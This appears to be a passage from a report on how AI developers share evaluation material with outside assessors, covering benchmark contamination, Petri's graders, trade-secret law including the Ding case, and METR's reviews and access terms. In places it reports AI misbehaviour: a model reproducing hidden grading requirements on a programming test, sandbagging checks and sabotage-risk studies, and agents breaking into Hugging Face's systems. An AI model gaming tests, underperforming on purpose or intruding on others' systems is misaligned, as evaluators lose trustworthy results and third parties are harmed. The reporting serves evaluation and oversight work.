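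It also helps to compare models' scores on the public and held-back parts early. *NitiBench+* ran 13 models on both its public and held-out questions and got nearly the same ranking, so a model that later does far better on the public part will stand out. It cites an earlier study in which some model families scored up to 13% worse on a private copy of a public arithmetic test. But *GIM* (2026) compared public and private results for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97 and no model whose public score looked inflated.

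None of this catches a developer that trains on similar questions, because such training raises both scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and repeats an experiment designed to reveal it, using altered versions of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, but drops this large are a good reason to vary the private questions as well as hide them.

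Evaluators can also make accidental contamination less likely. *AgentFairBench* (2026) includes a canary, a distinctive string of characters, in both the public and private parts of its test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, though a dishonest developer can ignore it.

### Petri, graders and elicitation

In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays a user and invents a situation for the model under test, and a third model grades the transcript. *Petri* (2025) describes a first release, built on Inspect, with 111 scenario instructions and 36 scoring scales. Because Anthropic published the grader, users can learn about its faults. As graders, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give only the lowest or highest mark, and GPT-5 seemed to mark OpenAI's models leniently. But a developer who knows the grader can train a model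 to get good marks from it. Anthropic reduces this risk by treating the scenarios and scales as examples and encouraging users to write their own.

Answer keys and hidden checks need more protection than the grading method. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a programming test. In 23% of its attempts, the model wrote out requirements that existed only in the hidden grading code, which its predecessor never did. The model kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. In a repeat of the experiment, a music task required four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

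Anthropic first released Petri without a filter it had used in its own audits to reject needlessly artificial scenarios. Three and a half months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a similar filter and 70 new scenarios. The filter and rewritten scenarios together cut the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47%. Until then, outside users had a less realistic test, though Anthropic had told them so. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any developer. An add-on for the third version can run tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software. Anyone can install it, but outsiders may still need the developer to supply the instructions and software.

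The filter is an elicitation technique, a way to find out what a model would really do or the most it can do. Other techniques give the model more attempts, better tools or extra training. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined reported how much effort went into elicitation. That figure is rough because the outside coders often disagreed.

Reporting the number of attempts and the computing time reveals almost nothing about the design. The best techniques are harder to justify publishing, because a prompt or tool that brings out a model's full ability in a test may also improve a commercial product. An evaluator can reasonably keep those techniques private and say that it used them.

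### Filters and transcripts

A safeguard filter typically gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers willing to reveal more could show evaluators the filters and their measured accuracy, and that the fullest disclosure would add the thresholds and the filters' own weights and training data. An attacker with those weights could test thousands of requests on their own computer without the developer noticing. As a compromise, the researchers propose a monitored environment where evaluators get only the access they need, for a limited time, and the developer keeps a log.

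A developer can reasonably keep a filter's threshold private, as long as the filter's protection doesn't depend on that secrecy. The threshold is like Kerckhoffs's key in that the developer can change it in minutes. But the developer can't move it far, because a stricter threshold blocks more innocent requests, and a patient attacker can estimate it from which requests get through.

Whether to publish a transcript depends mostly on whether its questions are public. Bandi and colleagues published worked solutions for their public tasks, including each call to an outside program and the evidence it returned, and withheld the same records for their private tasks. Anthropic published shortened transcripts from Petri, whose scenarios were already public.

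### Safety methods that make models more capable

Some safety research would help even a rival with no interest in safety. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would get higher ratings. Researchers intended it to make models behave as people wanted, but it also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, describes the technique's overall effect as widely debated. Research into a model's internal workings can also help such a rival if it reveals ways to make the model more efficient.

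The case for withholding such work is that publication speeds up every developer, including careless ones, and that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI, including published test scenarios, may become more likely to misbehave. But if a company withholds a technique, others may release models that it would have made safer, and researchers waste time repeating one another's work. The essay suggests some less admirable reasons for secrecy, such as wanting to be "the only safe lab" or hiding a technique that the company finds too expensive to use. It says that benign causes, such as lack of time to write the work up, probably explain most unpublished safety research.

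Evidence about what companies withhold is anecdotal and mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work relevant to existential risk was published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A senior Anthropic researcher reportedly said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort.

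Self-driving car companies have had a similar dispute over crash data. In interviews the essay cites, people in the industry called safety knowledge a competitive advantage, and some worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data would reveal the design of its AI.

In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The published terms don't appear to cover methods for reducing the risks, which are often the most valuable to share and the hardest to give to a competitor.

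A developer deciding whether to publish such a method could ask how much it would improve a rival's model and how much harm might follow if the rival didn't have it. If both amounts are large, the developer can first share the method with a few vetted researchers, or delay publication for a fixed period. Either choice lets the developer reconsider later, whereas publication is permanent and ends any trade-secret claim to what it reveals.

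## Protecting know-how by law before outsiders see it

A developer can share know-how privately and keep its trade-secret claim, but only if it was already protecting the information when someone took it. It therefore has to do most of the legal work before an evaluator sees anything.

### Reasonable measures

The US statute requires "reasonable measures" without listing any. Lawyers usually point to passwords, locked rooms, limits on who can open a document, and signed confidentiality agreements. Prosecutors don't have to show that nobody ever disclosed the secret, according to the Ninth Circuit's notes on its jury instruction.

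When know-how goes to an outsider, the confidentiality agreement matters most, because it creates the duty the outsider would break by passing the secret on. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a person who received a secret under a duty of confidence misappropriates it by disclosing or using it without consent. So does a third person who gets it from them and has reason to know about the duty. If every page is clearly marked confidential, that third person would find it hard to claim they didn't know.

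Before an evaluator receives a description of a safeguard filter, for example, the two sides should sign an agreement stating what the description is for, who may read it, which machines may hold it, and when the evaluator must delete it. The duty of confidentiality should last as long as the information stays secret, since some American courts have ruled against owners partly because they let such agreements expire after a few years. The agreement should also state what the evaluator may publish, because otherwise the developer could later use it to suppress a bad result.

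In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a federal appeals court held that information a company had described in meetings lost its protection because the company hadn't confirmed afterwards in writing which information was confidential, as its agreement required. Developers and evaluators explain a lot to each other on calls, where this step is easy to forget, so someone should send an email afterwards identifying what was confidential. They shouldn't mark everything confidential, because readers stop taking the label seriously and a defence lawyer can argue that the owner never decided what its secrets were.

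Access logs help to show that the owner took precautions, and they can later show who copied what and when. But somebody has to read them, because an owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it "by the exercise of reasonable diligence". A thief could argue that the three years began when the copying appeared in the log, even if nobody read the entry.

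The statute allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, although a contract can forbid reverse engineering. An evaluator's staff may also use the general skill they gain from testing one developer's model when they test another's. But under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, a novel compilation of public information can qualify as a secret. This could help an evaluator whose test questions come from published virology papers, if it guards the collection.

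### What an open licence gives up

Publishing a tool under an open licence ends the secrecy of everything in it, even if the licence bans commercial use and even for readers who never accept it. Developers need to check a code repository's history before making it public, since deleted files may still be there.

The owner keeps its copyright, which covers the code as written but not the method behind it. A rival infringes that copyright if it copies the code without the notice the MIT licence requires, but usually not if it learns the method from the code and writes its own version.

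A patent can protect a method after publication, but the owner has to apply in time. American law generally allows a year after the inventor's own disclosure. European patent law has no general grace period, so a developer that publishes before applying usually can't get a patent there. The software licence also affects patent rights. Under Apache 2.0, which covers Singapore's Project Moonshot, contributors give users a licence to any of their patents that their contributions necessarily infringe, and a user who sues over patents in the software loses that licence. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Apache 2.0 also gives no general right to use trade marks, so others can distribute an altered copy of a safety tool but can't present it as the official one.

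Secrets disclosed by accident are harder to protect. The statute covers a person who learns a secret by mistake only if they knew or had reason to know of the mistake before materially changing their position, for instance by building a product on the secret. A developer that sends an evaluator the wrong file should therefore tell the evaluator at once. Notice helps much less after a public leak like that of Claude Code. Once competitors have the contents, the owner may have only copyright to rely on when it asks websites to remove the copies.

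### Suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a trade secret's owner sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The owner must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Under the United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court can award the owner's actual loss plus any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that sum, so an owner that proves a $10 million loss could receive as much as $30 million.

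A court can also order the defendant to stop using the secret. But it can't stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". So a developer can't use the Act to keep an evaluator's former employee from joining a rival just because that employee read the developer's documents.

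In extraordinary circumstances a judge can order officers to seize property without warning the person who has it. The applicant must clearly show, among other things, that:

- an ordinary order wouldn't work because the person would evade it;
- the person has the secret and the property in their possession;
- they would hide or destroy it if they had notice;
- the applicant hasn't publicised the request.

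A federal officer carries out the seizure, and the applicant may not take part. The court holds the material and must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date. The applicant must also post security, because anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue. This procedure is well suited to recovering files on a departing employee's laptop, but it does little about a copy on a server in Shanghai.

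The law covers conduct abroad by American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and by anyone else if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. A foreign company that acts entirely abroad may fall outside it. Even where the law applies, a judgment is of little use against a company with no American assets.

### Reports to officials

No confidentiality agreement can take away a person's right to report a crime. The United States Code (2018) gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. According to PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it extends to contractors and consultants but doesn't excuse obtaining the material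 by unauthorised means. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

For AI safety, the important limit is that the immunity covers only disclosures about a "violation of law". Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help design a pathogen, but the developer has done nothing illegal. An employee of the evaluator who sends the secret details to an official may have no immunity under this section, however serious the danger. The section also doesn't mention foreign officials, so an American engineer couldn't count on it when disclosing secrets to the UK's AI Security Institute. A well-drafted agreement therefore names the agencies that an evaluator may warn about a danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

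The trade-secret chapter doesn't prohibit "otherwise lawful activity" by American government bodies. So a developer that gives secrets to a federal testing institute has to rely on its agreement with the institute and on other laws, including one that punishes federal employees for disclosing trade secrets without authority. The Constitution may also limit laws that force a developer to disclose trade secrets.

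### Theft and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, defined in the United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Both cover stealing, copying or sending a trade secret without authority, knowingly receiving a stolen one, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the offender means to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or an agent or body it controls; knowing that it will benefit is enough |
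| Harm to the owner | The offender intends it or knows it will happen | Prosecutors needn't prove it |
| Link to a product or service in commerce | Required | Not required |
| Maximum for a person | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to it if greater | $10 million, or three times the value if greater |

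A stolen secret's value to an organisation includes the research costs it avoided. A company that saved $40 million by stealing a training method could face a fine of up to $120 million for either crime.

Proving that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government replaces some other requirements and raises the penalties. Doyle (2014) explains in *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* that a prosecutor who can show this foreign purpose doesn't need to show that the thief knew the owner would suffer. But the foreign purpose is often much harder to prove. The Act defines a foreign instrumentality broadly, including companies that a government substantially owns, sponsors or manages, but a company doesn't qualify merely by being Chinese.

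### United States v. Linwei Ding

The prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding tested how both crimes apply to AI secrets. The files he took described the chips in its AI data centres, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

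From the spring of 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. According to the original indictment, copying through the notes application helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, but the government's announcement of the verdict gave a much lower page count.

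Meanwhile he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and setting up another, Zhisuan. While he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he was at work. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had given a public presentation to investors in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That was about a year and a half after the first uploads, and Google seems to have caught him because of his public promotion rather than through a security alert.

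The government said 105 of the documents were trade secrets. It sorted them into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category. The defence argued that Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the confidentiality labels were incoherent. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that in their opening statement they accused prosecutors of turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. They also pointed out that Ding had never sold the files or passed them on.

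On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the conviction lasted less than seven months.

Judge Vince Chhabria first rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, mainly because the best evidence of a link to the Chinese state dated from after the alleged thefts. The government had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence was his application that autumn to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China catch up in computing power. Prosecutors argued that he had planned this from the beginning. They also cited his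 download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, but Chhabria said they hadn't presented that to the jury as a theft.

The judge wrote that even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). An owner that wants prosecutors to prove espionage therefore needs dated records of more than the copying, such as travel, outside jobs and contacts with investors, which may show what the thief intended at the time.

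On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the seven thefts. Each carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort" and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

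The theft convictions are some comfort to large developers because they suggest that a jury can find a company's protective measures reasonable even when a very large number of people had access. Developers would be unwise to rely on this, since a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an owner with better labels and shorter access lists wouldn't have had to argue that its measures were reasonable.

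Prosecutors had even less success against a foreign state's own company. They accused Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, of obtaining DuPont's process for making a white pigment through Walter Liew, a California engineer whose contracts with the group were worth about $28 million. Liew received a 15-year sentence in 2014. The two sides in the Pangang case argued for years over how to serve the company with a summons and whether it had sovereign immunity. The case reached trial on 7 July 2026, and the government dropped it for good six days later without explanation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The law firm concludes that criminal prosecution is often the hardest way to get a result.

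### The EU and the UK

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as American law does, and it also permits reverse engineering of products on the market. The clearest difference for safety work is that the Directive protects people who reveal a secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they act to protect the general public interest. This is broader than the American immunity, because the conduct needn't be illegal and the Directive doesn't limit who may receive the information. It is less clear how far the protection covers disclosures about a dangerous model whose developer has done nothing wrong.

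The Directive covers civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to member states. In Germany the maximum prison sentence is usually three years, but it rises to five in some cases, such as when the offender knows that someone will use the secret abroad. A German prosecutor can therefore seek the higher penalty without showing a link to a foreign government, which the Ding prosecution failed to show.

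The UK adopted the Directive's definition in 2018 regulations, which it kept after leaving the EU. Under the older law of confidence, a court can also hold someone to a duty of secrecy without a written contract if the circumstances made the duty obvious. Britain has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, but the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority for a foreign power or with the intention of benefiting one. British prosecutors would probably also have had trouble with the dates in Ding's case.

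### What satisfies a court may not stop a state

Courts ask whether an owner's precautions were reasonable. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) instead takes a security engineer's approach, defining five security levels by which attackers each would stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
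| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, with perhaps 100 people and $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion |

Agreements, labels and logs help in court at every level, but on their own they would hardly raise a developer above the second level. To stop insiders and criminal groups, the study recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme to detect insider threats. Its authors thought the fifth level was out of reach at the time and would require government help. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it said they weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

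Google's measures satisfied the jury, but one employee used a notes application to get past them for about a year. He wasn't a sophisticated attacker. A foreign intelligence service could recruit someone in the same position and teach them to copy less conspicuously and avoid drawing attention through investor presentations.

RAND designed its security levels for model weights, and some of the best protections for weights do little for know-how. One is to limit how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, limiting the outgoing connection to about 32 kilobytes a second means a thief would need a year to send them. At that speed, 14,000 pages of text, or about 42 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page, would get out in 22 minutes. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights examines the harder problem of protecting know-how, and some of the leaks it describes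 involve no data transfer at all.

A developer should still sign the agreement and mark the documents, because otherwise it may have no claim against anyone. But those steps mostly deter people who have something to lose in an American or European court. If a foreign state would spend millions to get the know-how, the developer has to consider what would happen if the evaluator's laptop were already compromised before deciding whether to let the document leave its own systems.

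## Choosing how much an outside evaluator may see

If an evaluator's laptop is compromised, the damage depends on what the developer has let the evaluator see. Developers have used four main arrangements so far.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can conclude | What could leak | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model on sale responds to the questions tried | The evaluator's questions, to the developer | Mostly the evaluator |
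| Early access under agreement | What an unreleased or unguarded model can do | Passwords to that model, its answers and reasoning, its release date | The developer usually approves the text |
| Review of an unredacted report | Whether the developer's argument holds, given the evidence supplied | Training details, commercial plans, weaknesses in security | The evaluator writes; the developer redacts and may hold a veto |
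| Staff inside the company | Whether the developer's account matches its own records | Almost anything the staff read or overhear | Whatever the two sides negotiate |

An evaluator with an ordinary account can mostly publish what it finds, but it usually has to sign away some of that freedom to get more access.

### From an ordinary account to an unreleased model

An evaluator who uses the public interface sees the model with its safeguards on, and the developer risks little beyond what it already risks with every customer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research from the duty of confidentiality if it uses a model version that OpenAI has made generally available.

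The terms are much stricter for early access. In the excerpts, OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator produces with them, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date of the proposed publication, so results on the finished product become easier to publish once it goes on sale. A version without safeguards never goes on sale, so results from it, which best show what the model can do, may need OpenAI's permission indefinitely.

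OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. Accuracy is a broader ground for objecting than confidentiality, because a developer can sincerely believe that an unwelcome finding is wrong.

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An evaluator can search that reasoning for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. In its summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Lawyers might reasonably check such a post for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff needed to approve it.

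METR (2025) described one such deletion in its *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review*. It had recommended that OpenAI set clearer criteria for dangerous levels of ability, and it compared an early draft of an OpenAI paper with the published version to show how the company had responded. OpenAI regards unpublished drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so, told readers what kind of passage it had removed, and said its conclusions hadn't changed. Comparing drafts gives good evidence of whether a company acts on advice, and such a comparison doesn't seem much like a trade secret.

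Evaluators used to have even less freedom. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. This was one reason METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's unredacted reports

An evaluator that reads a developer's full risk report can examine the developer's argument as well as its model. Anthropic gave METR this access for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small METR team received the unredacted text, including five passages withheld from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

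Some of the answers exposed problems in the evidence. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of the unscanned tasks, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks, and said the results had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

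METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objected to much of the reasoning. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It published both versions of its review and recommends the earlier one, which covers the original report (METR, 2026). This is useful because readers can see what the evaluator thought before the developer responded.

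A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covered the risk that a model could automate scientific research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

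METR also received the questionnaire. The least worrying answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and months of public use without trouble. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate in its review, which Anthropic could have vetoed but didn't.

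### What a redaction statement leaves to trust

In March METR assessed the five withheld passages on their general scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the passage it labelled as public safety.

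METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. It said that, overall, the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions. In an earlier pilot review, METR (2025) also found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

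Anthropic then checked METR's review before publication and had it rephrase one point. METR had learned privately how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of the previous model, and thought the changes were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behaviour offered little reassurance about the new one. The published review keeps that judgement but reveals less about the changes. Those details were both a trade secret and safety evidence, so readers can't judge whether METR's doubt is justified.

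With a redaction statement, the reader therefore knows that someone outside the company, with a reputation to lose, has read the redacted passages and doesn't think they change the conclusion. That rules out the crudest abuse, in which a developer redacts a sentence that contradicts its conclusion. The reader still has to trust the outsider's judgement and trust the developer to have handed over everything relevant. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave other private information out of the report. The May review covered Anthropic's February risk report, which relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in that report.

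The material a company gives outside evaluators can be incomplete, as an investigation at OpenAI showed. In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying the incident. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had not noticed the gaps, they could honestly have written that no redaction affected their conclusions.

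The two nonprofits edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Few evaluators are so candid, and the admission is a reason not to read too much into the tone of any such report.

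A veto over publication also lets a developer choose which reviews readers see. If a developer commissioned five reviews and suppressed the two harshest, the other three could each be accurate and still leave readers with too favorable a picture. Anthropic held a general veto over both of METR's 2026 reviews described above, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to give developers control over redactions only.

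A good statement should therefore include what the evaluator asked for and didn't get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closer. Its summary states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no participating company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can look up the exceptions, but the statement can't cover a document that METR didn't know existed.

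### How an evaluator keeps secrets

METR can offer this kind of assurance only if developers trust it with the material. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which staff mark on documents and chat channels so that nobody has to remember which one applies. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a separate copy of METR's code.

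The rules also cover leaks that involve no files. Someone walking past a meeting room can read the name of an event on the booking display. A researcher who confirms that METR doesn't have access to one model reveals something about the others. Staff must be careful about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

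METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026), published in August, reports an incident that tested these rules. In March, a researcher put AI agents on a personal cloud server with a faulty login, which silently stopped checking who was entering. An attacker asked an agent for its key to a model provider's service, then used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally cause heavy use and odd errors, and because the credits were free, so no bill arrived. METR's separation of staff limited the damage in this case, since the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the key worked only for public models.

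In the other incident, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer, and a bug could have given outsiders unpublished data. The database should have held only material from public models, but it also contained some from sensitive ones. An outside security researcher reported the flaw in May, while hackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models were probing METR's systems. METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited the flaw. It later moved its public services onto separate infrastructure so that a similar mistake couldn't expose internal data. A developer choosing an evaluator should ask for this kind of history as well as a list of controls.

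### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Developers took longer to accept outsiders working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' sources said that as recently as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

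The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take know-how to rivals. One proposal was to have their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. The second would be hard to staff because the field has so few qualified people.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that give six METR employees company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because it fears leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. The six can't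 show their work to METR colleagues, even those on other projects with Anthropic. This restriction protects the same secrets as a ban on working for two developers would, while letting METR keep several clients.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four firms may see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. OpenAI is thus willing in principle to show some assessors code that Anthropic might treat as off limits, but each assessor has a narrower assignment. METR will study one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. The blogger thezvi welcomes the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief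 executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of an internal risk team | What each agreed assessment needs; no access to Slack |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, architecture | Material outside the agreed scope |
| Veto | None over METR's findings | None over a whole report, but some kinds of result can't appear |
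| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI can ask for one |

The right to ask for a delay comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A short delay can be sensible if a report describes a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Without a fixed limit, though, a developer could keep asking for delays until the model was no longer in use.

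OpenAI's most unusual condition is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings. The condition keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but evaluators interview employees partly to learn what the documents leave out, and those facts will be the hardest to establish independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

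Anthropic's terms for METR are better for publication, because the redaction categories are narrow and METR can challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. But Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest still need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

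Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

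### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

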